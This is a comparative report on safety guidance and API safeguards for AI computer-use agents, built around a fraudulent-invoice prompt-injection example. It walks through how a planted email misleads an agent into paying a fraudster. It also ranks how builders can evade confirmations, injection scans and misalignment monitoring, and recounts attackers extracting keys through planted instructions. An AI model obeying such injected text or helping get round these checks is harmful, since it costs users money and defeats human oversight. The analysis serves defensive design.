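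Logs can help builders prevent a loss from happening again. Google tells builders to record prompts, screenshots, the actions the model proposed and the actions the harness carried out. Recording proposed and executed actions separately shows whether the model made a bad proposal or the harness mishandled a good one. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, adds the time of each approval and the name of the person who gave it. Without that record, the importer and the bookkeeping company could be unable to settle a dispute over whether anyone approved a payment.

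Anthropic asks builders to tell end users about the risks before enabling computer use. The warning lets end users limit the damage in advance, though it doesn't make the agent any safer. For example, an importer that knows a fraudulent email can sometimes mislead the agent can give it a bank account that holds only a week's worth of payments.

### How binding the advice is

Anthropic's computer-use guide introduces its four main precautions with "consider taking precautions such as". OpenAI and Google mostly give direct instructions. OpenAI, for example, tells builders to keep an allowlist and block everything else.

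| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | "Consider" a virtual machine or container | Use one "whenever possible" | Listed among the things a builder needs to set up |
| Network limits | "Consider" an allowlist | Keep an allowlist and block everything else | Use a blocklist or, better, an allowlist |
| Passwords | "Consider" withholding them | Keep them out of the agent's environment | Sample instruction to ask before any login |
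| Confirmation | "Consider" asking a person | A production system "must" enforce the rules for each kind of action | Ask whenever Google's system flags an action; further rules are optional |

A builder told to consider something can probably comply just by thinking about it. Elsewhere on the page, Anthropic says computer use "requires" a sandboxed environment, but Claude would work just as well without one, on the bookkeeper's everyday laptop.

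Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool*, the guide for customers who use the same models through Google's cloud service, has the clearest link between an instruction to builders and a contract. When Google's safety system flags an action as needing confirmation, the builder "must" ask the end user, and Google Cloud adds that its terms of service forbid bypassing the request. This rule covers only flagged actions, so if the system doesn't flag the importer's payment, the builder decides whether to ask anyone.

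Google's guide for builders who use the Gemini API directly also tells them to ask for confirmation, but doesn't mention the terms of service. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbade customers to bypass safety features that block harmful content. A request to confirm a payment is not obviously such a feature, so a builder who skipped it could have argued that this didn't break the terms.

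OpenAI's usage policy requires human review without defining it, and the documentation helps fill that gap. A builder who follows OpenAI's rule to ask immediately before each financial transaction would have a good case that it complied with the policy. For payments like the importer's, Anthropic's customers have only the word "consider" as guidance.

### The fraudulent invoice, one precaution at a time

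The importer owes $4,800 to a chair maker whose account number, ending in 4471, is in the ledger. An email in the chair maker's name says the company has changed banks and asks for payment today to an account ending in 9026. This example assumes that the model treats the email as genuine every time. In practice it might not, since Anthropic and OpenAI both train their models to resist such messages, but the precautions are for the times when that training fails.

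If the builder takes no precautions, the agent runs on the bookkeeping company's server with the importer's bank login in its prompt. After reading the email, the model proposes replacing the account number in the ledger, and the harness makes the change. The model then proposes paying $4,800 to the account in the ledger, and the harness sends the payment. The agent reports that it has paid the invoice, and nothing looks wrong until the real chair maker asks for its money, perhaps a month later. By then the agent may have paid the next invoice to the fraudster as well, because the false number is still in the ledger. The fraudster could also have asked for the bank login.

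If the builder only sandboxes the agent by moving it into a well-configured container, the $4,800 still goes to the fraudster, because the agent needs access to the payment tool from inside the container to pay invoices. If the email had carried a malicious attachment, the container would probably have kept it away from the server and other customers' records.

A sandbox separates resources that the agent may use from resources that it may not. A genuine payment and a fraudulent one use the same resources, because both go to the same bank through the same tool and with the same login. They differ only in a few digits, and the sandbox has no information about which digits belong to the chair maker. To be sure of stopping the fraud, it would have to stop all payments.

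OpenAI says this kind of attack needs a source, which is a way for the attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. For the invoice agent, the source is the inbox and the sink is the payment tool. Removing either would prevent this kind of attack, but the agent could no longer do its job.

A network allowlist doesn't help here either, because the importer's bank has to be on it. But it would stop the agent from sending the bank login to the fraudster's website, which could prevent a much larger loss.

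An allowlist of payees restricts the payment tool itself and works much better. The harness compares the account number in each proposed payment with a list of approved accounts, and it refuses to pay 9026 because that account isn't on the list. But the builder has to keep the list where the agent can't change it. If the payment tool looks up approved accounts in the ledger and the agent can edit the ledger, the agent can update the supplier's details and then pay a supplier on file. Each step looks legitimate, and the attack succeeds. Suppliers do sometimes change banks, so a person will have to update the list, and the fraudster will try to persuade that person instead.

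The harness finds that the proposed account differs from the one on file and pauses the payment for the bookkeeper to confirm. The confirmation shows her that the agent is trying to send $4,800 to an account ending in 9026, that the importer has always paid the chair maker at an account ending in 4471, and that the new number came from an email received this morning. She phones the chair maker on the number in her own records, learns that its account hasn't changed, and declines the payment.

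A confirmation screen that showed only a $4,800 payment to the chair maker could easily fail. She would probably approve it, because she was expecting that invoice and the amount is right. The confirmation would also fail if the model wrote it, since a model misled by the email would describe the new number as the supplier's updated details. The harness has to take the old number from a record the agent can't edit, and it has to send exactly the payment she approved.

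OpenAI advises giving reviewers access to the original material, which is sensible when an agent summarises notes. Here the original material is the fraudulent email, and reading it more carefully might only make the bookkeeper more confident in it, so she needs information that didn't come from the fraudster.

The confirmation and the payee list work well together. The harness can let payments to known accounts go through up to a limit, and require her confirmation only for new accounts and unusually large amounts. If three of the importer's suppliers change banks in a year, she will have time to phone each of them.

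### What the sample code does by default

Builders may copy the sample code and skip the advice beside it. Google's sample includes a function for getting the user's confirmation when Google flags an action, but the function prints the reason for the warning and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The code then reports to Google that someone has acknowledged the warning. The accompanying text tells builders to ask the end user, and a comment notes that the function could return "TERMINATE" instead, but a builder who pastes the code unchanged has an agent that continues past warnings without asking anyone. Google's complete agent loop, earlier on the page, doesn't check for warnings. The sample also runs its browser without a sandbox, next to a comment recommending one for production.

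Google Cloud's version of the same function displays the warning and waits for someone to type yes or no. If they type no, the run ends. The difference is about four lines of code, so brevity is a poor reason to leave the confirmation step out of the other guide.

Anthropic's simplified loop executes every action Claude requests, in order, without asking anyone first. The fuller reference implementation runs in a container, so a builder who starts from it gets a sandbox by default.

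OpenAI's sample for running model-written scripts is the most cautious of these. It prints each script and runs it only if someone types "yes". OpenAI calls this a conservative demonstration and says that a production system needs rules for particular actions instead. Asking for approval each time is a safe way to start but awkward in the long term, because a bookkeeper can't judge whether 40 lines of Python will pay the right supplier, and a builder will soon want to remove a question that comes up before every script. OpenAI warns that removing the question does not put the other controls in place.

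### What the advice leaves open

None of the three companies' computer-use guides defines a competent reviewer. OpenAI and Google mostly refer to "the user", as if the person who gave the agent its task were sitting in front of the screen, but an invoice agent may run at two in the morning. OpenAI asks that reviewers know the system's limitations and have the information they need to verify its output, but it sets no standard for training or authority. OpenAI's agent-building kit allows "a person or policy" to approve a sensitive action, so an automatic rule could do it. The importer's warehouse manager, covering for the bookkeeper during her holiday, could press "approve" without knowing any of the suppliers, and the builder would still have followed the documentation.

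AWS goes a little further by recommending a time limit for each decision and a substitute when the usual reviewer is unavailable. This helps when a payment needs approval at two in the morning, but the builder still has to choose a suitable substitute.

The companies' lists of consequential actions don't match. Anthropic's includes accepting cookies as well as completing financial transactions. Google's sample instruction has the agent ask before every login and download, whereas OpenAI lets the agent log in to a site if the original request gave permission. The most dangerous step in the invoice attack, changing a number in a ledger, is easy to overlook because it moves no money. Google's sample covers modifying financial records and bank account numbers. OpenAI's list doesn't name this step, although its separate rule about typing financial information into forms arguably applies.

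AWS suggests sorting actions into three tiers by risk and reversibility. The agent performs low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs an operator about medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before anything high-risk or irreversible. This method is reasonable, but it can fail when a builder rates each action separately. For example, a ledger entry looks harmless because someone can correct it in seconds, but it becomes irreversible once the agent has made a payment that relies on it.

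Asking for approval of every action is a poor safeguard. If the invoice agent followed Google's sample instruction literally, it might ask before logging in to the mailbox, downloading the invoice, updating the ledger, paying the supplier and emailing them. At 40 invoices a week, that makes up to 200 questions, and the person answering would click through the important one as quickly as the rest. AWS calls such clicks "rubber-stamp approvals".

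OpenAI recommends testing against a wide range of inputs but doesn't say how many attacks to try or what failure rate is acceptable. Even a perfect score on a fairly large test can be weak evidence. If a builder tries 100 fraudulent emails and the agent resists all of them, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fraudster who sent 100 such emails would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also understates the risk, because it assumes that real attacks resemble the ones in the test, and a fraudster who fails will try something different.

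How much testing is enough therefore depends on what happens after the model makes a mistake. A 3% failure rate would be alarming if the agent could pay any account, but might be tolerable if every payment to a new account had to wait for the bookkeeper's phone call. In that case, the builder should also test whether the harness pauses and whether the bookkeeper notices the false number among the week's ordinary invoices.

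## Safeguards built into the API

Some safeguards run on the developer's servers, so the builder doesn't have to install them. Every request passes through those servers, which lets the developer attach a warning to a proposed action, withhold a reply or refuse to continue the task. But several of these controls depend on the builder's software to work.

### How an API safety check works

An API safety check is a warning attached to a model's proposed action, and the builder's software must answer it before the task can continue. Suppose the importer's bank has no payment interface for software, so the invoice agent pays through the bank's website, using OpenAI's computer tool to click and type. *Computer Use (preview) in Azure OpenAI*, Microsoft's guide for customers who use OpenAI's models through its cloud, describes three checks for an earlier preview model. One looks for malicious instructions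 in the screenshot. The other two use the current page's address to check whether the site is relevant to the task and whether it is sensitive.

If the fraudster's email triggers the first check, the exchange goes like this:

1. The harness sends a screenshot of the inbox with the email open.
2. The reply contains the model's next action, such as a left click at a certain point, and a list called `pending_safety_checks`. The list has one entry, with an ID, the code `malicious_instructions` and a message explaining the warning.
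3. The harness shows the action to the end user, who confirms that the model is behaving as intended.
4. The harness performs the click and takes a new screenshot.
5. The harness sends the new screenshot along with a list called `acknowledged_safety_checks`, into which it has copied the ID, code and message.

If the second list is missing, the API returns an error and the agent can't continue, but the harness may already have performed the click. If that click was on "Confirm payment", the bank has already received the order. Only the third step can prevent the payment, and it runs entirely in the builder's software. Microsoft's sample code prompts the user before it clicks.

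The two checks on the web address work only if the harness sends the address, and sending it is optional. On a sensitive site, Microsoft wants an end user to watch the agent actively, and suggests measuring whether that person is interacting with the application. An invoice agent that runs unattended at two in the morning would fail that test.

The current version of OpenAI's tool can still return pending checks. OpenAI's sample code stops when it receives one, and OpenAI tells builders to add a human approval step only if their application can handle the checks. This default is safe because a builder who copies the code gets an agent that stops at a warning.

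### What an acknowledgement proves

Google's computer-use tool works in a similar way. A proposed action may come with a `safety_decision`, which allows the action, blocks it or requires confirmation. If the end user confirms, the harness performs the action and adds a `safety_acknowledgement` field to the result.

In *ComputerUseToolset*, the GitHub user anant-acog described what happens when that field is missing. The developer had used Google's agent-building kit to collect information from a company's website. When a confirmation box appeared, the developer clicked "Yes", but Google's API still rejected the next request, with an error that the harness had to acknowledge the safety decision. The kit had apparently left out the field.

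Steel, a company that rents out cloud browsers for agents, publishes starter code for OpenAI's computer use tool in several programming languages. According to Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use*, the code acknowledges every safety check automatically. OpenAI's API accepts the acknowledgment even if nobody has looked at the warning. Steel says this is suitable for a demonstration, but that in production a person should approve each check. In the Python and TypeScript versions, a builder can turn off automatic acknowledgment by changing one setting, but a pending check then raises an error, and the builder still has to write the approval step.

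An acknowledgement therefore proves that the software returned the right field, but not that a person saw the warning, understood it or had the authority to approve the action. To check those things, the developer would need to reach the end user directly, but in a third-party agent every message passes through the builder's harness.

Developers also have reasons to automate the response to confirmation requests. Google's examples of actions that need confirmation include ticking a check-box and clicking on a cookie banner, and few people will read such warnings carefully for long. In *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer whose agent kept failing asked how to stop the error or have the agent ignore it. One of the warnings was about malicious instructions. The programmer seems to have mistaken it for a technical fault, which is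 understandable because it appeared as an error.

The acknowledgement has some value as a record. A builder whose software reports confirmations that never happened can hardly claim it wasn't warned. An earlier version of Google's guide made the duty clearer, because it banned bypassing confirmations, as Google Cloud still does, and its sample code waited for a yes or no. Google has since removed both from the guide.

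### Agents that use function calls or scripts

The original invoice agent calls the bookkeeping company's own functions instead of clicking through a website, and OpenAI's pending checks probably don't cover these calls.

*Class ResponseComputerToolCall*, the reference page for one part of OpenAI's Java library, lists pending checks as a property of a computer call, the object that carries clicks and keystrokes. An ordinary function call is a different object. In OpenAI's sample where GPT-6 Astra writes scripts, the harness receives a function call, runs the script and returns its output with the call's ID. The sample has no code to receive or answer a warning. OpenAI doesn't say outright that this setup lacks the checks, but the reference page and the sample are fairly strong evidence that it does.

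A builder who follows OpenAI's recommendation to use scripts with Astra probably loses the pending checks without choosing to. That leaves only the builder's own permission checks, though a good payee list would protect the importer better than a pending check.

The difference has a practical basis, since a click has the same meaning for every customer, whereas a function called `submit_batch` could pay 40 suppliers or save a draft. OpenAI receives the name and description of each function, so it could in principle warn about one described as making payments, but the warning's reliability would depend on how well the builder had described the function.

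### Scans and policies that builders can switch off

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each offer a scan for prompt injection in computer use, but the scans respond differently to a suspected injection. Anthropic's steers Claude to check whether the instruction came from the builder before acting on it, and the run continues. Google's blocks execution, and OpenAI's raises the pending check described above.

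Blocking is the safest response for an agent that nobody is watching, although a false alarm leaves the remaining invoices unpaid until morning. Anthropic's approach avoids that delay but relies on Claude's own judgement.

Anthropic's scan is on by default, while Google's is off. Builders have to ask support to turn off Anthropic's scan, so Anthropic knows which customers have opted out and can ask why. Turning on Google's scan takes one line, which sets `enable_prompt_injection_detection` to true, but a builder who never reads that part of the guide gets no scan.

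Both companies describe these scans as applying to computer use. Google scans screenshots, and Anthropic scans what the computer-use tools return. Neither scan appears to cover an email that reaches the model as plain text through the bookkeeping company's own inbox function.

Google also has seven categories of safety policy that help determine when an action needs confirmation:

- financial transactions
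- changes to sensitive records
- emails and other messages
- new accounts
- changes to files and other data
- cookie and privacy prompts
- legal agreements

The first two apply to the invoice fraud. Changing the chair maker's account number in the ledger would modify a financial record, and the payment would be a transaction, so the bookkeeper might get two chances to notice the false number.

A builder can switch off some of these policies by listing them under `disabled_safety_policies`. Google's example disables the data-modification policy for an agent that archives old log files, which is sensible because a person would learn nothing from approving each file. A builder could also try to disable the financial-transactions policy to avoid payment confirmations, but Google says only that "select" policies can be overridden and doesn't say which. Disabling a policy, which Google permits,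 has the same practical effect as acknowledging its warnings automatically.

### Monitoring that can stop a run

OpenAI also has a control that does not depend on the type of tool. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions to check whether the agent is following its instructions properly. The system focuses on access to sensitive data, transfers of that data and destructive changes. When it finds a possible problem, it can refuse the agent's next request with the error code `misalignment_policy_violation`. The API gives the builder no warning to acknowledge, and OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* confirms that nobody can resume an API conversation stopped this way.

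Coverage depends on how the builder connects to the model. OpenAI can stop a conversation on its Responses API only if it can recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. This requires the builder to use one of three features: reasoning that OpenAI keeps between calls, a connection that stays open, or OpenAI's method of shortening a long history. Without any of them, OpenAI still monitors the requests and can alert the builder, but it does not stop the run. This system doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API. Two builders with the same model and tools can therefore have quite different protection, perhaps because one of them wanted to save money or keep old code working.

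The review also happens after the model has replied, while the harness keeps running. If a coding agent proposes deleting an online shop's live database, the harness may execute the command before the monitor finishes its review. OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. If the agent was going to delete the backups next, the monitor might still prevent that.

A safety alert would probably help less if the agent paid an invoice to the wrong account. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the categories of alert as unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity and "other". This payment would have to be classed as "other". It may also look like what the builder asked for, because the agent was told to pay invoices.

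### Blocks on biology and hacking requests

Builders have the least control over the safeguards against dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check can delay a reply, and that OpenAI may then withhold the content. Replies can normally stream, meaning that the text arrives as the model writes it, but when OpenAI suspects a violation, it may hold the stream back until the check is complete. If the reply fails the check, the builder's software receives no text. This protection works with any harness because a withheld tool call never reaches the harness and so can't be executed.

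OpenAI's response to suspected hacking depends partly on whether it stores the customer's requests. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that customers may temporarily lose access to the model if suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. For customers with zero data retention, whose requests OpenAI does not keep, it may also block individual requests. The error from a blocked request can arrive in the middle of a streamed reply, so the harness needs to wait for a complete response before it acts. OpenAI tells builders never to execute a partly generated action.

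Anthropic runs classifiers, automated systems that sort requests by risk, on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns an ordinary reply with `refusal` as the reason for stopping, rather than an error. A harness that checks only for errors could treat this reply as the end of the task and wrongly report that the task was finished.

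The builder can usually send the declined request to another Claude model, and Anthropic can make the switch automatically. Anthropic intends this fallback. It restricts its most capable models more tightly and accepts that its next-most-capable model can answer most of what Fable's safeguards block.

These blocks protect the public from a customer or from users of the customer's product. They do not help an honest builder whose agent pays a fraudster.

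### Safety identifiers

When OpenAI detects misuse, it may not know which end user is responsible. If the bookkeeping company has 2,000 clients, all their requests reach OpenAI under one account. A safety identifier is a stable code that the builder attaches to each end user's requests so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the others. OpenAI advises builders to create the code by hashing a username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original.

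Identifiers are recommended but not required. Builders have a reason to use them, because the whole organisation can lose access to a model if there is suspicious activity without an identifier. For a company with 2,000 clients, that is a much larger loss than one blocked client.

OpenAI can't tell whether the codes correspond to actual end users, though. A builder could send a new random string with each request, making each one seem to come from a different person. A blocked end user can also open another account with the builder, so OpenAI asks builders to prevent that. In the invoice fraud, the code would identify the importer, since the fraudster has no account with the bookkeeping company.

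### Verified access

Blocking hacking requests also hinders professional security testers, so OpenAI and Anthropic let approved customers do work that they block for others.

In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, approval for the first level, Daybreak Blue, covers only a particular person or service, account, model and product. The second level, Daybreak Red, needs separate approval. OpenAI also requires customers of its GPT-6 Cyber model to set up a list of permitted internet addresses before they send requests. In the life sciences, OpenAI has a special access programme for customers who need a less restricted service.

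Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Anthropic says that everyday work, such as reviewing code and fixing known flaws, doesn't require it. Applicants are asked to describe their security work and attest that they have the security controls their tier requires. Individual researchers can apply only for the Defense tier. According to an earlier version of the programme's page, customers also had to let Anthropic retain their data, which Anthropic could then examine if a customer misused the access.

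These programmes show that a developer can demand precautions before it grants access, but an attestation is still only the applicant's word. Approval also covers the model, while the agent's behaviour depends on everything around it. OpenAI says Trusted Access "doesn't configure your tools, environment, or engagement scope". If a security firm has permission to test one client's network, its agent could still attack another company because of a mistyped address. OpenAI tells approved customers to compare each proposed tool call with the agreed scope, using a review system they have to build themselves, and to refuse the call if that system is unavailable.

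### Agents that the developer hosts

An AI developer can regain control over part of the execution step by running the agent's environment and sessions itself, while the builder still designs the agent. Anthropic offers this through Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI through its Agents API.

According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a builder that runs its own loop receives a refusal and decides what to do next. In Managed Agents, the refused turn ends and the session goes idle without any action from the builder's harness.

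Hosting also lets a developer ensure that an isolated environment exists, which it can't otherwise do. For agents that use the web, OpenAI offers a hosted browser through the Agents API, so the agent doesn't have to run on the bookkeeper's laptop. But hosting doesn't cover some of the agents that most need isolation. Anthropic's computer-use tool isn't currently available in Managed Agents, so a builder whose agent operates a whole desktop has to provide that desktop.

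A hosted environment may also belong to a third company. OpenAI lists partners, including Browserbase and Daytona, that supply browsers or desktops for agents. The builder then has to set the partner's network rules and close the session when a run fails. This arrangement gives the developer no control over the machine.

Even when the developer hosts everything, the builder chooses the instructions, the connected accounts and the person who approves payments. For sensitive security work, OpenAI advises builders to review proposed tool calls and set independent limits on files and networks, whether they use its Agents API or run agents themselves. If the bookkeeping company connects the importer's bank account to a hosted agent, that agent could also send the fraudulent $4,800 payment. OpenAI or Anthropic would have a better record of the payment, but would know no more about which account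 belongs to the chair maker.

OpenAI sometimes executes a call without hosting the whole agent. A builder can connect a remote tool through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services, and OpenAI's API then contacts the service directly. If the call needs approval, OpenAI first sends a request to the builder's software. This is better timed than a pending check on a click, because OpenAI can wait for the answer before it acts. But the builder's software answers the request, so the builder can automate this approval too.

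### How easily a builder can avoid each control

The table ranks the controls from hardest to easiest to avoid. Many builders will avoid a control by accident, for instance because they prefer function calls to clicks.

| Control | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|
| Blocks on biology and hacking requests | Use a less restricted model, or obtain the developer's approval |
| Verified access | Overstate one's own security measures in the application |
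| OpenAI's misalignment monitoring | Use the Chat Completions API |
| Anthropic's injection scan | Ask support to turn it off, or use tools that it doesn't cover |
| Developer-hosted environment | Run the agent somewhere else |
| Google's safety decisions | Disable the policy where Google allows it, or acknowledge automatically |
| OpenAI's pending checks | Acknowledge automatically, or use function calls |
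| Google's injection scan | Do nothing, since it is off by default |
| Safety identifiers | Leave them out, or make them up |

The middle of the order is debatable. A hosted environment is optional, so builders can avoid it more easily than Anthropic's scan, but those who choose it get real isolation. A builder can answer every pending check correctly without any review taking place.

The ranking is close to the reverse of what would help the importer. The highest-ranked controls stop customers from misusing a model, and they work because the developer can withhold the model's reply. Several lower-ranked controls address planted instructions or risky actions, and for these the developer needs accurate information from the harness, a pause before the action, or both. The original invoice agent, which has its own functions for email and payments, would probably receive neither Google's safety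 decisions nor OpenAI's pending checks. If it ran on a covered OpenAI model, the misalignment monitor might examine the payment, but quite possibly after the bank had sent the money.

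## Whether developers can detect and punish breaches

A builder who avoids the technical controls still has to follow the usage policy. To enforce it, the developer has to see the conduct, recognise it as a breach, find out who is responsible and impose a sanction with real consequences for the builder.

Developers catch many hackers and fraudsters, who often come back under new names. A ban would badly hurt an established company that skips a required review, but the developer will probably never learn that the review didn't happen.

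The invoice agent is a poor test of this because Anthropic doesn't require anyone to review the agent's payments. Suppose instead that the bookkeeping company adds the feature that gives the importer's owner personal tax advice and skips the required review to save money.

### What API traffic shows

Anthropic receives the company's instructions to Claude, the owner's expenses and Claude's recommendation that she deduct $300, so it could easily tell that Claude is giving tax advice to an individual. The company's software then either shows her the recommendation at once or queues it for an accountant, and Anthropic can't tell which from the data its servers receive.

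Later requests may contain clues, but they rarely settle the matter.

| Question | Possible clue in the traffic | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent in a sandbox? | File names and error messages that its commands return | A container may still hold the company's passwords |
| Did a person review the action? | The time before the harness reports a result | A delay may only mean that the bank's website was slow |
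| Was the reviewer qualified? | Usually none | The builder may state a job title that nobody can check |
| Do end users know they are dealing with AI? | The instructions and the agent's first message | The notice may appear elsewhere on the screen |

Timing is probably the most useful of these clues. If an agent proposes 300 rejection emails and the harness reports each one as sent within a second, nobody reviewed them one at a time. But a recruiter might have approved the whole list beforehand in another program, so the developer would have to ask. The tax feature may leave no clue, because the exchange can end with Claude's advice.

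### How long the evidence lasts

Anthropic can check a request automatically while processing it, but investigating the request later requires a stored copy. Anthropic's *API and data retention* confirms that no such copy exists for customers with zero data retention.

In June 2026 Anthropic ruled out zero retention for its most capable models and kept prompts and replies for at least 30 days, even when customers reached the models through another company's cloud. It also promised to limit its own access to the stored data. Anthropic records each time someone opens the data, and deletes it after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise.

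Thirty days is long enough to investigate a burst of hacking but may be too short to investigate a mistake that takes longer to surface. The real chair maker might take a month to ask for its money, and the importer's owner might not discover a wrong deduction until the tax authority writes to her a year later.

Many business customers thought the 30-day data retention requirement was too long. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it made the models difficult for them to use with sensitive information, and that Anthropic dropped it in September. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the automated monitoring but lets customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. An investigator would then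 presumably need the customer's cooperation to read the data.

In the meantime, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. The tax feature probably wouldn't qualify, since the bookkeeping company sells it to outside clients. Customers without this permission must turn on 30-day retention before using these models, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

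When a builder uses Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic may have no stored copy of traffic that breaks its policy. Anthropic says that the cloud provider is the data processor for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the version that Google manages, and it refers customers to that provider's documentation for the retention rules.

### Recognising a breach

Even a complete record of a model's exchanges can fail to reveal a breach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 fake users chatted with at least 25,000 real people. The studio had instructed Claude never to disclose that it was automated, but the instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app. The studio committed fraud by advertising the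 service as fully human and charging people to continue, which no single exchange showed.

Anthropic had similar trouble with a customer who was buying goods for Russian government and defence buyers, because each request for a quote or a list of suppliers looked like routine office work.

A request to write malware is much easier to recognise. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking, after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. The researchers compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations. About 560 of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

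Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers were asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, though Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

The study can't measure what proportion of hackers Anthropic catches, because it covers only 832 accounts that Anthropic banned and that had enough detail to classify. Any total used for comparison would also leave out hackers whom Anthropic never noticed.

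The highest-scoring attacker was GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and scored 100, the maximum. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let the agent carry out successive stages of an attack. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques would have ranked the group with dozens of medium-risk accounts. To recognise such a campaign, the developer has to follow a long series of actions, many of which a legitimate security tester would also take.

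The scoring method could in principle help with carelessness. Guru and colleagues add the scores for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible impact instead of multiplying them, so a zero for one doesn't cancel the others. Someone who accidentally produces a self-spreading attack program while experimenting would still score high enough to attract attention. But that person has produced something dangerous that a monitor can find, whereas the tax feature produces only tax advice, much of it probably correct.

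### Finding the person responsible

A developer can see who pays for an account, but that may not be who is using the model. Anthropic investigated an account that someone had used to draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Banning the account cut off all of these customers without identifying any of them.

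Stolen API keys make it harder to tell who is responsible for a breach, because the traffic appears to come from the key's rightful owner. One criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, blending the attacks into the owners' normal traffic. If Anthropic cancels a stolen key, it stops the attack but also stops the owner's product from working.

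The largest case in the September report involved distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and is a normal technique when a company has permission. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, who were collecting Claude's reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. At the peak, they sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, which a busy coding agent could plausibly generate. Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

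Moonshot, another Chinese developer, was even harder to detect by looking at individual accounts. Over ten days, it sent Claude almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Anthropic now tries to trace groups of accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity.

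OpenAI has also warned about distillation since early 2025. These numbers come only from Anthropic, and other developers may be better or worse at finding such networks.

### How quickly bans take effect

The three weeks and the month show that a stolen key can stay useful for weeks, much longer than an attack can take. In one case, the same criminal group was stealing a software company's data in bulk within hours of first entering its systems. The two periods are not detection times, because Anthropic may have noticed the activity earlier and watched it, or the attacker may have moved on before anyone noticed.

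In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier immediately blocked a request for help with research that could make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts that month and worked with partners to take down the networks behind them. But the operator returned within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners that offered zero data retention.

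Sometimes Anthropic learns of misuse from outsiders. After a tip from a group of investigators who track the Wagner mercenary company, it found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic that had been using Claude to write radio scripts and forge government documents. The importer's owner is much less likely to send a tip, because she has no reason to know that Anthropic required an accountant to check her deductions.

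### Sanctions for careless design

Anthropic says its September report covers operations in which people tried to use Claude for malicious activity. A company that merely left out a review step wouldn't appear in it, so the report can't show whether Anthropic ever punishes such companies. The study of 832 accounts has the same limitation.

Careless builders appear in the report as victims. An AI company ran automated evaluations in a sandbox that also held its working API keys for several providers. A Russian-speaking attacker planted instructions in the material under evaluation to extract the keys, then used them to attack the company and unrelated targets. OpenAI warns builders not to put credentials in the container because of this risk. Anthropic fairly calls the company a victim, but the way the company built its system was part of the reason other organisations were attacked.

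Anthropic also says that attackers most commonly get keys from legitimate customers who have left them in public code, mobile apps or websites. In the report, it advises treating the keys as seriously as other production credentials.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy requires a sandbox, so a developer could hardly punish a company just for lacking one. A missing reviewer can be a breach, as with the tax feature. But a developer that found out would probably ask the company to fix the problem before cutting off a paying customer, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. Public sanctions would therefore be rare even if private warnings were common.

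### The restriction on Claude subscriptions

Anthropic has acted against large numbers of ordinary customers over the agent software they used, but the dispute was about billing. A Claude subscription costs a flat monthly fee, while API customers pay for what they use. Some subscribers connected their accounts to outside agents, which can run all day.

In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside software that presented itself as Claude Code to use a subscription. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses*, the filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic had to reverse those bans. In April Anthropic announced that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, or similar tools.

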